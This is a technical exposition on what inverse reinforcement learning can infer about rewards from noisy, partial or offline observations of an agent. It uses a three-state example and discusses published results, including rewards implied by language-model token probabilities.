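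The first row follows from the probabilities. For the second, setting v to zero makes each reward the base-2 logarithm of the action's probability. Moving from state 1 to state 2 then has a reward of −1 and leads to a state where every action has a reward of −1.58. Moving to state 3 has a reward of −1.32, but the agent can then stay there for a reward of −0.03 per step, so this route gives more reward overall. The agent still goes to state 2 more often, because its actions there are more random and earn it a large entropy bonus. Skalse and Abate mention in passing that an entropy-maximising agent may take a suboptimal action more often than the optimal one.

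### When the noise model is wrong

All six equations come from an assumption about how the agent makes mistakes. The assumption fails most mildly when the formula is right but η is unknown. The policy then determines only the product ηA. For example, probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½ could come from an agent with η = ln 2 that loses 1 per mistake, or from one with η = 2 ln 2 that loses ½ per mistake.

A better formula would not avoid this, because low stakes and heavy noise always look alike for agents whose choices respond smoothly to the stakes. Suppose that an agent's behaviour varied continuously with its reward, but multiplying the reward by a positive number did not change it. Shrinking any reward towards zero would then leave the behaviour unchanged, so by continuity that behaviour would equal the behaviour under the zero reward. Every reward would therefore produce the same behaviour. Skalse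 and Abate prove this as Proposition 61.

Losing the scale does little harm, because multiplying every advantage by the same positive number preserves the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with the wrong η still ranks policies correctly, even if the true η depends arbitrarily on the reward (Theorem 57). They prove the same for the entropy weight in the other model (Theorem 59).

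Both theorems also imply that this is the only error guaranteed to preserve the ranking. If the agent's carefulness varies from state to state, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose that in state 1 its η is only half of ln 2, so it moves to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.41. An observer who assumes ln 2 everywhere concludes that a mistake in state 1 loses ½, when it actually loses 1. One policy starting in state 1 moves to state 2 by mistake, then to state 3, and stays, which loses 1. Another goes straight to state 3 but then keeps moving back and forth between states 3 and 2, which loses ½ + ⅛ + 1/32 + … = ⅔. The observer believes that the first policy loses only ½ and wrongly ranks it above the second.

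The observer still identifies the best action in every state, and someone who only wants the optimal policy can tolerate much larger errors. By Theorem 56 of Skalse and Abate, the Boltzmann model recovers the right optimal policies from any agent that takes every action with positive probability and the optimal ones most often, whatever the shape of the noise. Entropy-maximising agents fall outside this class, as the last table shows. The strict optimality model does not tolerate such errors.

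Whether people satisfy even the weaker condition is an empirical question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite evidence that noisy rationality explains human choices better than perfect rationality on various data sets, but also work showing that it can fail because people deviate from rationality systematically. Under the noise formula, a person who keeps making the same mistake appears to prefer its result.

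### An unknown planner

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the extreme case of this objection, in which an observer knows the whole policy but nothing about the planner, the rule that turns a reward into a policy. Their Theorem 1 shows that every reward remains possible, because for any policy there is a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward.

Suppose that the agent in the three-state example always moves to state 3. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper supplies three simple explanations for any such policy:

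- The agent has zero reward everywhere and follows a fixed habit of moving to state 3.
- It gets 1 for moving to state 3 and greedily takes the largest immediate reward.
- It gets −1 for moving to state 3 and always takes the smallest immediate reward.

Watching the agent in more environments may not help, because planners that ignore or reverse the reward can explain its behaviour there too. A policy based on a wrong guess about the reward can also perform badly. Using a result about corrupted reward signals, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy, there is a reward under which it falls short of the optimum by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

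The paper's more surprising argument is that an observer cannot dismiss the strange explanations in the usual way, by preferring simpler ones. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward. Any compatible pair generates the policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three explanations above need only a few instructions beyond the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible. A realistic account of a person would be longer because it would have to list their biases. Any account, realistic or not, also has a counterpart of about the same length in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner tries to minimise it.

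The simplicity argument is less conclusive than Theorem 1. Program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the realistic account the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has managed to define. But the mirror image is hard to rule out by simplicity in any language that can express a minus sign.

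The noise formula assumes a particular planner, including the sign of η. With η = −ln 2, the probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½ fit an agent that gets 1 for moving to state 1 or 2 and 0 for moving to state 3, and that picks the worst action most often. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions that rule out such readings normative, because they do not follow from observation. Requiring η to be positive is a weak assumption that few people would dispute. The exponential form is a much stronger assumption, and the sizes of the advantages depend on it.

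### Variables missing from the record

Behaviour can look noisy even when the agent never makes a mistake. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A is better for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, treatment B is better for the rest, and doctors always prescribe the better one. If the data set omits blood pressure, the doctors seem to face identical patients and to choose A 25% of the time. Conventional IRL would treat B as the better treatment and a quarter of the decisions as mistakes.

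The noise formula would also assign a loss to the supposed mistakes. B is three times as frequent as A, so the inferred loss is ln 3/η. This number reflects how common low blood pressure is, not how much harm the wrong treatment would do.

The same thing can happen in the three-state example. Suppose that before each move a signal shows the agent which destination has reward 1. It is state 3 with probability ½, and states 1 and 2 with probability ¼ each. The agent always moves to the rewarded state. If the data omit the signal, the recorded policy has ¼, ¼ and ½ in every row, and the observer infers that moving to state 3 is rewarded and that the agent makes many mistakes. The observer could not correct this error from the table of probabilities. A signal that stayed the same for a whole episode would be easier to detect, because the agent would keep returning to one destination, a pattern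 that independent noise would not produce.

Benac and colleagues assume that the experts are close to optimal and ask how much missing information would make their actions look that way. Their method first fits one reward function to all the episodes with the ordinary maximum causal entropy model. It then freezes this reward and gives each episode its own adjustment, which can raise or lower the reward of particular actions in particular regions of the state space. A penalty keeps the adjustments small. It applies once per episode, so explaining several decisions by one hidden fact incurs only one penalty. The average size of the adjustments is the measure of missing information. This measure depends on the noise parameter, which is the same scale problem that an unknown η creates, so Benac and colleagues hold the parameter fixed in all comparisons.

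They tested the method on simulated navigation, a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, and intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. In the navigation tasks, the observer could see the agent's position but not the facts it used to decide whether to turn left or right.

| Task | What the observer lacks or sees | Actions matched, ordinary IRL | Actions matched, with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
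|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Lacks one hidden fact, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | Lacks one hidden fact, two turns | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Lacks two hidden facts, two turns | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | Sees all but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy | Sees time and two tissue features | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy | Sees time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
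| Intensive care | Sees all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Sees time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Sees time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages cover only the regions where the agent has to turn. The jump in accuracy is weak evidence, since the method fits each episode's adjustment to the same actions it is then tested on. The sizes of the adjustments are more convincing. In the navigation tasks they vary with the number of hidden facts rather than the number of turns, and in the intensive-care data they barely change when the observer gains features that predict little.

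The size of the adjustments doesn't distinguish missing information from error. The intensive-care adjustments still average 5.63 when every recorded feature is available. This could reflect what clinicians noticed at the bedside, differences of opinion among them, or mistakes. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the doctors or the data more.

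### A bound on the loss instead of a noise model

An observer who distrusts the exponential formula can assume less. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers an observer who watches an optimal agent and one or more weaker ones, and knows only a limit ξ on how much value each weaker agent loses. Its example is a racing team that employs professionals, test drivers and juniors. The team may have a good idea of how far behind the juniors are without any theory of how they go wrong.

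The optimal agent supplies the usual inequalities on the reward. Each weaker agent adds one inequality per state: its expected discounted sum of losses from that state must not exceed ξ. These inequalities are linear in the advantages and involve only the actions that the weaker agent takes and the optimal agent avoids. A weaker agent is therefore most informative if it acts very differently from the optimal agent but does nearly as well. In Poiani and colleagues' smallest example, the two agents choose different actions in a single state, and the difference between the rewards of those actions must lie between 0 and ξ.

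The three-state example shows how much weaker this bound is than a noise model. Suppose the optimal agent always moves to state 3 and the other agent moves to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½. The second agent errs half the time and loses 1 with each mistake, so its total loss is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, and the tightest true bound is ξ = 1. From the same probabilities, the noise formula gives six equations, which fix every advantage, while the bound gives three inequalities. These allow the loss from staying in state 1, for instance, to be anything from 0 to 3.2, though it can be 3.2 only if the other five mistakes have zero loss. All six losses could also be zero, so the bound does not even exclude the zero reward.

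The optimal policy puts no upper limit on the losses, so having one adds information. The conclusion holds whatever mistakes the weaker agent makes, random or systematic, as long as ξ is correct.

### Rewards read from the scores of language models

For most agents, the observer has to estimate the noisy policy from demonstrations, but this isn't necessary for a language model whose scores are available. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and in the standard setting chooses each token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. This is the noise formula with η = 1 and the scores in place of the Q-values. Anyone with access to the scores can therefore calculate the probability of every possible next token after any text.

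*Beyond Imitation* (2025) sets this up as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. Texts have a limited length, so the sums of rewards stay finite without discounting.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, hope to use this correspondence to replace reward models, the systems that developers train on expensive human judgements to grade a language model's answers. They argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains such a reward, and prove that it is equivalent to one learned through IRL from a fixed set of demonstrations. *LC-ERD* (2026) makes a similar argument and recovers the reward by treating the scores f as soft Q-values and inverting the soft Bellman equation. Without discounting, the reward for adding token a to text s, which produces text s', is

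r(s,a) = f(s,a) − ln Σ_b exp(f(s',b))

Lemma 2 shows a gap in this step. Training on next-token prediction adjusts the probabilities, which do not change if we add 10 to every score after a particular text. But the formula then gives a reward that is 10 higher for every token that follows this text and 10 lower for the token that completed it. *LC-ERD* concludes that the scores are the soft Q-function because the two training problems have the same set of best solutions. That set, however, contains every such shifted version of the scores, and each version gives different rewards to individual tokens.

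Other papers make weaker claims. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) says that a language model is an optimal soft Q-function under "some reward". *Beyond Imitation* describes the reward as unique up to potential shaping. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in each state, the optimal Q-values and the scores deviate from their own averages by the same amounts. This leaves the averages undetermined, as Lemma 2 requires. The paper then uses the scores as token-level rewards in REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for training a policy.

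The ambiguity disappears for complete answers. Adding up the rewards along an answer cancels all the intermediate values, leaving the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer, plus a number that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt are therefore ranked by their probability under the model. Longer answers also tend to score lower, since each extra token adds the logarithm of its probability, which is zero or negative.

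A high score of this kind means that an answer resembles the text the model was trained on. It measures quality only if the people who wrote that text were all pursuing one goal, with the kind of noise given in the formula. Missing variables are a serious problem for this assumption. If a model gives one continuation a probability of 25% and another 75%, the writers may have been unsure which was better, or two groups of writers may each have known exactly what they meant. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also reports that rewards implicit in a language model's probabilities generalise worse than those of models built explicitly to predict rewards, which is a practical reason for caution.

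## When only some actions in a state are known

A record of behaviour may cover only part of a row of the policy table. A hospital may log every prescription of one drug but not what doctors chose instead. A colleague may mention that the agent never takes a certain action, without saying which ones it does take.

State 1 of the example has three actions. A partial row constrains only their advantages, A(1,1), A(1,2) and A(1,3). The state values are still arbitrary, so we can keep V = 2 everywhere to get concrete rewards. Each reward in the row is then 1 + A(1,j). We derived the constraints below directly from the two models of the agent, except where we name a source.

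### Not seen and never played

Under the strict reading, an optimal agent plays every optimal action and no others. Suppose the observer has seen it move to state 3 but doesn't know whether it plays the other two actions. Then A(1,3) is zero, and A(1,1) and A(1,2) are each zero or negative. The agent may avoid the other actions because they are worse, or it may play them too, unseen by the observer.

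If the observer knows this much about every state, the compatible rewards are exactly Ng and Russell's feasible set for "always move to state 3", including the zero reward. Their weak reading therefore also describes an observer who knows one optimal action per state and makes no claim about the other actions.

If the observer instead knows that the agent never stays in state 1, then A(1,1) is strictly negative and at least one of the other two advantages is zero, but the observer can't tell which. If the observer had merely not seen the agent stay, A(1,1) could also be zero, because staying might tie with the best action.

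| What the observer knows about state 1 | Constraint on the advantages | Actions that may be optimal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plays action 3 | A(1,3) = 0, the others at most 0 | 3 alone; 1 and 3; 2 and 3; all three |
| The agent never plays action 1 | A(1,1) < 0, the larger of the others is 0 | 2 alone; 3 alone; 2 and 3 |
| The agent plays action 3 and never action 1 | A(1,3) = 0, A(1,1) < 0, A(1,2) at most 0 | 3 alone; 2 and 3 |
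| The agent plays action 3 and no other | A(1,3) = 0, the others negative | 3 alone |
| The agent plays actions 2 and 3 and no other | A(1,2) = A(1,3) = 0, A(1,1) < 0 | 2 and 3 |

The number of entries in the last column is a poor measure of how much the observer has learned. Seeing action 3 leaves four possibilities and ruling out action 1 leaves three, but most of the four are ties, which require at least two Q-values to be exactly equal. If every ordering of the three Q-values is equally likely beforehand, seeing action 3 eliminates two-thirds of the possible rows, while ruling out action 1 eliminates only one-third.

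Ruling out an action also leaves a set of possible rewards that can contain two rewards but not their average. For example, with the true rewards in states 2 and 3, the rows (0, 1, −9) and (0, −9, 1) for state 1 both fit the observation that the agent never stays in state 1. The agent moves to state 2 under the first row and to state 3 under the second. The average of the two rows is (0, −4, −4). Staying in state 1 forever then yields 0 and leaving yields −3, so staying is optimal under the averaged reward. By contrast, seeing the agent take action 3 gives a list of linear inequalities, and the average of two rewards that satisfy them satisfies them too.

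The observer could also know the exact probability of an action. Melo and colleagues assume that the agent splits its choices equally among the optimal actions, so if π(1,3) = ½, exactly one other action ties with action 3, but the observer would not know which one. Skalse and Abate leave out this kind of information and describe an optimal policy only by which actions it takes, because they would not normally expect the split among equally good actions to depend on the reward. That seems right for people, who have no reason to choose evenly among things they like equally.

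### An agent that leaves out optimal actions

In the cases so far, the agent took every optimal action and only the record was incomplete, but an agent may also never take some optimal actions. Skalse and colleagues call an optimal policy "maximally supportive" if it takes every optimal action with positive probability. An agent that always breaks ties the same way does not meet this condition.

If an agent leaves out an optimal action for at least one reward function, its policy does not always determine which policies are optimal, even if the observer knows the whole policy and the agent's rule for breaking ties (Skalse and Abate, Theorem 51).

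The agent that habitually takes the highest-numbered of the best actions shows why. Compare two reward rows for state 1:

- With (0, 1, 1), moving to state 2 and moving to state 3 are equally good, and the agent moves to state 3.
- With (0, 0, 1), only moving to state 3 is optimal, and the agent moves to state 3.

The behaviour is the same in both cases, but a policy that moves from state 1 to state 2 is optimal only under the first row. Knowing the agent's habit does not help distinguish the cases, because the habit makes them look alike.

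If this agent stays in state 1, the observer can conclude that both other actions are worse, since it breaks ties in their favor. If it moves to state 2, action 3 must be worse, but action 1 may tie. Only a move to state 3 leaves all four possibilities open.

Skalse and Abate's proof covers every way of breaking ties, including rules under which the agent sometimes plays several actions. The first step is to count the possible patterns of optimal actions. Three actions have seven non-empty subsets, so the three-state example has 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 patterns, and an agent could show equally many lists of actions. For the list to identify the pattern in every case, the agent would have to show a different list for each pattern.

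An agent that sometimes leaves out an optimal action can't play a different list of actions for every pattern of optimal actions. Suppose that when all three actions tie in state 1, the agent plays only actions 2 and 3. Under a second reward, exactly actions 2 and 3 are optimal there, and nothing changes in the other states. If the agent plays both, two different patterns produce the same list. If it plays only one, say action 3, then a third reward that makes action 3 alone optimal produces the same list as the second, because the agent has to play action 3. (If the agent's omissions also change what it plays in other states, the same step works on the whole list of actions.) Each step shortens the list, which can't shrink forever because the agent must do something in every state. So there are always two patterns with the same list.

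The theorem matters less to someone who only wants a good policy, because only one of the two possible errors can lose reward. If the true row is (0, 0, 1) and the observer infers (0, 1, 1), a policy computed from the inferred reward may move to state 2, which loses 1. If the true row is (0, 1, 1) and the observer infers (0, 0, 1), the computed policy moves to state 3 and loses nothing. An observer who knows the full policy can therefore treat every unplayed action as worse without losing any reward in this environment. Skalse and Abate count both errors because they require the inferred and true rewards to have exactly the same optimal policies. That stricter requirement is right when the aim is to learn what someone wants, because the observer would otherwise mistake a habitual choice between equally good actions for a preference.

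### The probability left over

For a noisy agent, any two known probabilities in a row fix a difference of Q-values. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the denominator, which is the only place where the remaining actions enter:

Q(1,3) − Q(1,1) = ln[π(1,3)/π(1,1)]/η

The observer needs only the ratio of two actions' probabilities to find the difference in their values. Suppose η = ln 2 and a log omits every move to state 2, but in it the agent moves to state 3 twice as often as it stays in state 1. Then action 3 is worth exactly 1 more than action 1. Action 2 could still be better than both or far worse, because the observer doesn't know how often the agent takes it.

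The probability itself is more informative than the ratio, because the whole row has to add up to 1. Suppose the observer knows that π(1,3) = ½ and nothing else about the row. Let u be the gap Q(1,1) − Q(1,3) and let w be the gap Q(1,2) − Q(1,3). With η = ln 2, the agent stays in state 1 with probability ½ · 2^u and moves to state 2 with probability ½ · 2^w. These must account for the other half, so

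2^u + 2^w = 1

Both terms are positive, so each is below 1, and both gaps are negative. The observer has learned that action 3 is the best action, without any information about the other two beyond the fact that they exist. Since action 3 is best, u and w are the advantages of actions 1 and 2. Choosing one determines the other:

| π(1,1) | π(1,2) | A(1,1) = u | A(1,2) = w | Reward row with V = 2 |
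|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 0.125 | 0.375 | −2 | −0.42 | (−1, 0.58, 1) |
| 0.0005 | 0.4995 | −10 | −0.001 | (−9, 0.999, 1) |

At least one of the two mistakes loses no more than 1, since otherwise the sum would fall below 1, but the other may lose any amount. An observer in this position can't rank a policy that sometimes stays in state 1 against one that sometimes moves to state 2.

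If the observer knows the probability of action 3 in each of the three states, the nine rewards must satisfy three equations. Six dimensions of the reward remain undetermined. Three are the state values, and the other three are the trade-offs between mistakes, one in each state. Knowing the remaining probabilities would determine the trade-offs.

These equations are nonlinear, so here too the average of two rewards that satisfy them may not satisfy them. With the reward in the last row of the table, the agent moves to state 3 half the time, and the same is true of its mirror image, in which actions 1 and 2 swap places. The average of the two rewards gives each mistake a loss of about 5, and an agent with that reward would move to state 3 about 94% of the time.

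With a slightly smaller probability, the observer no longer knows which action is best. If π(1,3) = 0.4, the other two actions share 0.6, which is 1.5 times as much, and the equation becomes

2^u + 2^w = 1.5

If the agent takes each of the other two actions with probability 0.3, action 3 is still the best. If it instead stays in state 1 with probability 0.5 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.1, staying is better than action 3 by 0.32. Whatever the two probabilities are, the equation guarantees that action 3 is less than 0.59 worse than the best action and that at least one of the other two is worse than action 3.

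### When a known action must be better

The same reasoning works for any number of actions. Let p be the known probability of action a, and let m be the probability that the known actions leave unaccounted for. Adding up over the unknown actions b gives

Σ_b exp(η[Q(s,b) − Q(s,a)]) = m/p

If at least two unknown actions share the leftover probability m, each has less than m, because the noise formula gives every action a positive probability. A known action a with probability p is therefore better than every unknown action if p is at least m. If p is smaller than m, one unknown action could have almost all of m and be better than a. A known action with probability at least m is the best in the state if it is also the most probable known action.

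If only one action's probability is unknown, it equals m, the probability left over from the known actions, so the observer knows the whole row. For example, if action 1 has probability 0.2 and action 3 has probability 0.4, then action 2 has probability 0.4, the same as action 3.

An upper limit on an action's probability is also informative. A noisy agent takes every action with some positive probability, so the nearest equivalent of "never played" is "very rarely played". Suppose the observer knows only that the agent stays in state 1 less than 1% of the time. The other two actions share more than 99%, so one of them has a probability above 49.5% and is at least 49.5 times as frequent as staying. With η = ln 2, staying therefore loses at least 5.6. If an optimal agent never stays, the observer learns only that staying loses something, not how much.

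The conclusion about the best action holds for all agents covered by Skalse and Abate's Theorem 56, which take the optimal actions most often. It does not depend on η or on the exponential formula, but it can fail for an entropy-maximising agent.

### Tokens missing from a language model's interface

Commercial language models provide partly known rows of this kind, because a company may disclose only some of the next-token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide now archived, describes an interface that returns the log probability of each token the model writes and of up to five of the most likely tokens at that position. *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, mentions the 20 most likely, which still leaves out most of the vocabulary.

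In one of OpenAI's examples, the model completes the sentence "My least favorite TV show is". The most likely next token is "My" (61.94%), which would start the sentence again, followed by "one" (17.75%) and "the" (5.08%). All other tokens share the remaining 15.23%. If we treat the model as a noisy agent with η = 1, the Q-value of "My" is 1.25 higher than that of "one" and 2.5 higher than that of "the".

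The leftover probability alone would show that "My" and "one" rank above every missing token, but not that "the" does. But the observer also knows that the interface lists the most likely tokens, so no missing token can have more than 5.08%. Each missing token is therefore at least 2.5 below "My", and at least three must share the leftover probability. The observer can't tell how far below "My" any particular missing token is, because its probability could be close to zero.

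For the shorter fragment "My least favorite TV show", the interface shows the same probability, 49.25%, for "is" and "My". Both have an advantage of zero, and the observer can see the tie. OpenAI's code runs the model at temperature 0, so it picks the most likely token instead of sampling. Someone who saw only the text would see one of the two tokens and could not tell that the other was equally good, as in Theorem 51.

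## When nothing is known about the policy in some states

A record of behaviour can also omit a state, either because the agent never goes there or because nobody is watching when it does. This is the third case that Melo and colleagues treat. The Q-values of an unobserved state can be any numbers, because its advantages only have to satisfy what is true in every state, that none is positive and at least one is zero.

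An observer also learns nothing about the policy in a state from never seeing the agent there. In the example, an optimal agent that starts in state 1 moves to state 3 and stays there. Its choices in those two states already imply that it never visits state 2, so an observer who knows them learns nothing more from not seeing it in state 2.

### Different information in different states

Melo and colleagues also allow mixtures, in which the observer has one kind of information about some states and another kind about others. Each condition applies only to the Q-values of its own state, so the free numbers simply add up. Take an observer who knows the noisy policy in state 1 (with η = ln 2), nothing about state 2, and one best action in state 3:

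| State | What the observer knows | Possible Q-values | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½ | (c − 1, c − 1, c) for any c | 1 |
| 2 | Nothing | Any three numbers | 3 |
| 3 | Action 3 is a best action | Any three numbers with the third at least as large as the others | 3 |

Seven of the nine dimensions remain undetermined. If the observer also learned the noisy policy in state 2, five would remain. The agent could be noisy in both states instead of perfect in one, with the observer knowing only its most frequent action in state 3.

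The two missing dimensions correspond to two equations. In terms of rewards, they are

r(1,1) = ½r(1,3) + ½r(3,3) − 1

r(1,2) = r(1,3) + r(3,3) − 1 − ½V(2)

Because the second equation contains V(2), this observer can't work out r(1,2) from the other rewards in states 1 and 3.

### Free Q-values and dependent rewards

Although the three Q-values in state 2 are free, the other six rewards limit what the three rewards there can be. Suppose the optimal agent starts in state 1, moves to state 3 and stays, and the observer knows the true rewards in states 1 and 3, which are 1 for moving to state 3 and 0 otherwise. The agent's behaviour has value 2 from either state. Moving to state 2 instead gives a reward of 0 and then half of V(2), so the agent's choice is optimal only if ½V(2) ≤ 2, which means V(2) is at most 4.

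This limits each reward in state 2:

- Moving to state 1 is worth r(2,1) + ½ · 2, so r(2,1) is at most 3.
- Staying forever is worth 2r(2,2), so r(2,2) is at most 2.
- Moving to state 3 is worth r(2,3) + ½ · 2, so r(2,3) is at most 3.

None of these rewards has a lower bound, and their upper bounds are high. The reward in state 2 could be almost three times as large as any the agent collects, and the agent would still be right to ignore it, because the first step of the detour gives no reward and the reward in state 2 comes a step late.

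A noisy agent reveals more about the unobserved state. It goes to state 2 a quarter of the time, so its policy there can be unknown only because nobody recorded it. Suppose the observer knows that the agent plays ¼, ¼ and ½ in states 1 and 3, again with η = ln 2, and knows the true rewards there. Moving from state 1 to state 2 must then be worth exactly 1 less than moving to state 3, which gives ½V(2) = 1, or V(2) = 2. States 1 and 3 are also worth 2, so wherever the best action in state 2 leads, its reward r must satisfy r + ½ · 2 = 2, which gives r = 1. The observer therefore knows that the largest reward in state 2 is exactly 1 without having seen a choice there, but doesn't know which action has it.

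This precision depends on the noise model, as before. If the agent maximises entropy as well as reward, the same probabilities fix the soft value of state 2 at 4, and the rewards there satisfy

2^r(2,1) + 2^r(2,2) + 2^r(2,3) = 4

The largest of the three is then at least 0.42 and below 2, because a state with several decent actions can have the same soft value as one with a single very good action.

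All these limits disappear if the observer doesn't know the rewards in states 1 and 3. Suppose moving from state 2 to state 1 has a reward of 99, which makes V(2) = 100. The optimal agent still avoids state 2 if going there has a reward of −48 or lower. In general, if V(2) rises by some amount, lowering r(1,2) and r(3,2) by half that amount leaves every Q-value in states 1 and 3 unchanged, so neither kind of agent would behave differently in those states. The rewards in state 2 can therefore be any three numbers, as long as r(1,2) and r(3,2) can be adjusted to compensate.

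The compensation also works in the other direction. Moving from state 1 to state 2 could have a reward of 1000 if every action in state 2 had a reward of −2000. The agent would avoid state 2 because of what awaited it there, not because of the trip, and its behaviour in states 1 and 3 cannot distinguish the two explanations. This is worse than for an observer who knows that the agent always moves to state 3, including from state 2. That observer has an upper bound on r(1,2) that depends only on the rewards for moving to state 3. Here, r(1,2) has no upper bound until something is known about state 2. (Restrictions on the reward that the observer knows in advance can carry information from one state to another in the same way.)

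### Optimal only where the agent goes

The feasible set in the earlier sections contains the rewards for which the policy is optimal in every state. Someone who has only watched the agent cannot apply this definition, because it depends on what the agent would do in states it never visits. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, replace it with a larger set: the rewards for which the agent's policy achieves the highest possible expected return from where it starts. They study tasks with a fixed number of steps and a deterministic policy, but the idea also works for the discounted example.

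Suppose a reward is correct in states 1 and 3 and has the row (2, 0, 0) in state 2. In state 2, the best action is to move to state 1, which has a value of 3, while moving to state 3 has a value of only 1. If the agent's full policy is "always move to state 3", the old feasible set excludes this reward because the policy is not optimal in state 2. The new set includes it because an agent that starts in state 1 never reaches state 2 under this policy, and a detour through state 2 would have a value of only 1½.

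Their Theorem 3.1 characterises the new set with inequalities like those for the old one. Call a policy a completion if it does what the agent does in the states the agent visits, and anything at all elsewhere. A reward belongs to the new set exactly when

Q^π̄(s, agent's action) ≥ Q^π̄(s,a)

for every completion π̄, every visited state s and every action a. Here Q^π̄ is the value of taking the action and then following π̄, rather than acting optimally.

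The theorem recovers the three ceilings in the example. There are three ways to complete the policy with a single action in state 2, namely moving to state 1, staying, or moving to state 3, and each produces one of the three bounds. (A completion that mixes these actions gives state 2 a value somewhere between theirs, so it adds no new bound.)

The inequality has to hold for every completion, because a reward can pass the test with one completion and fail it with another. Suppose the row in state 2 is (5, 0, 0). If the completion moves from state 2 to state 3, state 2 is worth only 1 and the detour looks poor, so a test using only this completion would accept the reward. But an agent that moved from state 2 back to state 1 would collect the 5, making state 2 worth 6 and the detour worth 3, which is more than the 2 the agent gets. Testing every completion includes the best one, and if a deviation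 is not worthwhile with the best continuation, it is not worthwhile with any other.

Lazzati and colleagues also show (Corollary D.1) that the new set is the union of the old feasible sets of all the completions, so a reward belongs to it if at least one completion is optimal in every state. For the row (2, 0, 0), that completion moves from state 2 to state 1. This description refers to "some" completion where the earlier one referred to "every", but the two are consistent. The earlier one requires that no behaviour in the unvisited states would make a different action better in a visited state, while this one requires that some completion be optimal everywhere. The single-action policies divide the rewards into 27 regions, and an observer who knows the policy in states 1 and 3 can narrow these to three, one for each possible best action in state 2.

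If someone trains a new agent on a reward from this set, from the same starting state, the observed policy should be among the best ones. The set does not determine what the new agent would do in state 2, but this is harmless unless the agent ends up there, for instance because the starting state changes.

Accepting only the rewards that satisfy the old definition for all three completions would exclude the true reward. This rule would guarantee that the policy is optimal everywhere, whatever the agent would have done in state 2. But the observer has never seen state 2, so any of the three actions there might be the agent's choice, and a reward would have to make all three equally good. The true reward doesn't, because it makes moving from state 2 to state 3 better than the other actions.

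### When the observer doesn't know where actions lead

So far the observer has known what every action does. An observer who learns about both the environment and the agent from the same recordings may not know this. If the agent only moves from state 1 to state 3 and stays there, the recordings show where action 3 leads from those two states, but not where the other actions lead or what any action does in state 2.

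Lazzati and colleagues assume that the observer has recordings of the expert and of a second policy, called the behavioural policy. They also assume that, in the states the expert visits, the behavioural policy takes the expert's actions with positive probability, and it may try others too. The observer cannot run further experiments, which is what "offline" means here. If the behavioural policy never tries an action in some state, even infinitely many recordings leave that action's effects there unknown, and many environments remain consistent with the data.

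They therefore bracket the feasible set between two others. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards compatible with the expert in every environment consistent with the data, and the super-feasible set contains those compatible in at least one. Rewards in the first set are certainly feasible and rewards outside the second are certainly not, but the data do not determine whether those in between are feasible.

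To see how far apart the two can be, return to the observer who knows the true rewards in states 1 and 3 and has watched only the optimal agent:

| Highest compatible reward in state 2 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observer knows where all actions lead | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Compatible in every environment consistent with the data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Compatible in at least one such environment | No limit | No limit | No limit |

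In the second row, each action in state 2 might lead back to state 2, so the agent might be able to collect the reward there forever. A reward of x at every step is worth 2x, which must not exceed 4. In the third row, the untried actions in states 1 and 3 might never lead to state 2. The agent could not reach state 2 then, so the rewards there would not matter. The true reward passes the strictest of these tests, since its largest entry in state 2 is 1.

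The gap closes if the behavioural policy covers every action in every state, or if the only actions it misses are in states that no policy can reach from the start. The rewards in those unreachable states can be anything, regardless of the rewards elsewhere, so it doesn't matter what the actions there do. State 2 in the example is not one of these states, because the agent can reach it.

Neither more data nor a better estimator can narrow the gap between the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets. By Theorem C.2 of Lazzati and colleagues, no learnable set fits more tightly on either side. Suppose a rule is meant to return only compatible rewards but returns one from outside the sub-feasible set. That reward is incompatible in some environment consistent with the data. The recordings would look the same in that environment, however many there were, so the rule would wrongly return the reward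 there too. Similarly, a rule meant to return every compatible reward cannot exclude a member of the super-feasible set, because it would also exclude that member in an environment where it is compatible.

### Recordings of the expert alone

In many applications there is no second policy, and the observer has only the expert's recordings. The observer can then be sure only of the rewards in the sub-feasible set, and under each of these the expert's action has at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in the same state (Proposition 8.1).

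The proof is that if nobody has seen what another action does, it might lead to the same next states as the expert's action. The future would then be the same after both, so the other action would be better if its immediate reward were even slightly higher.

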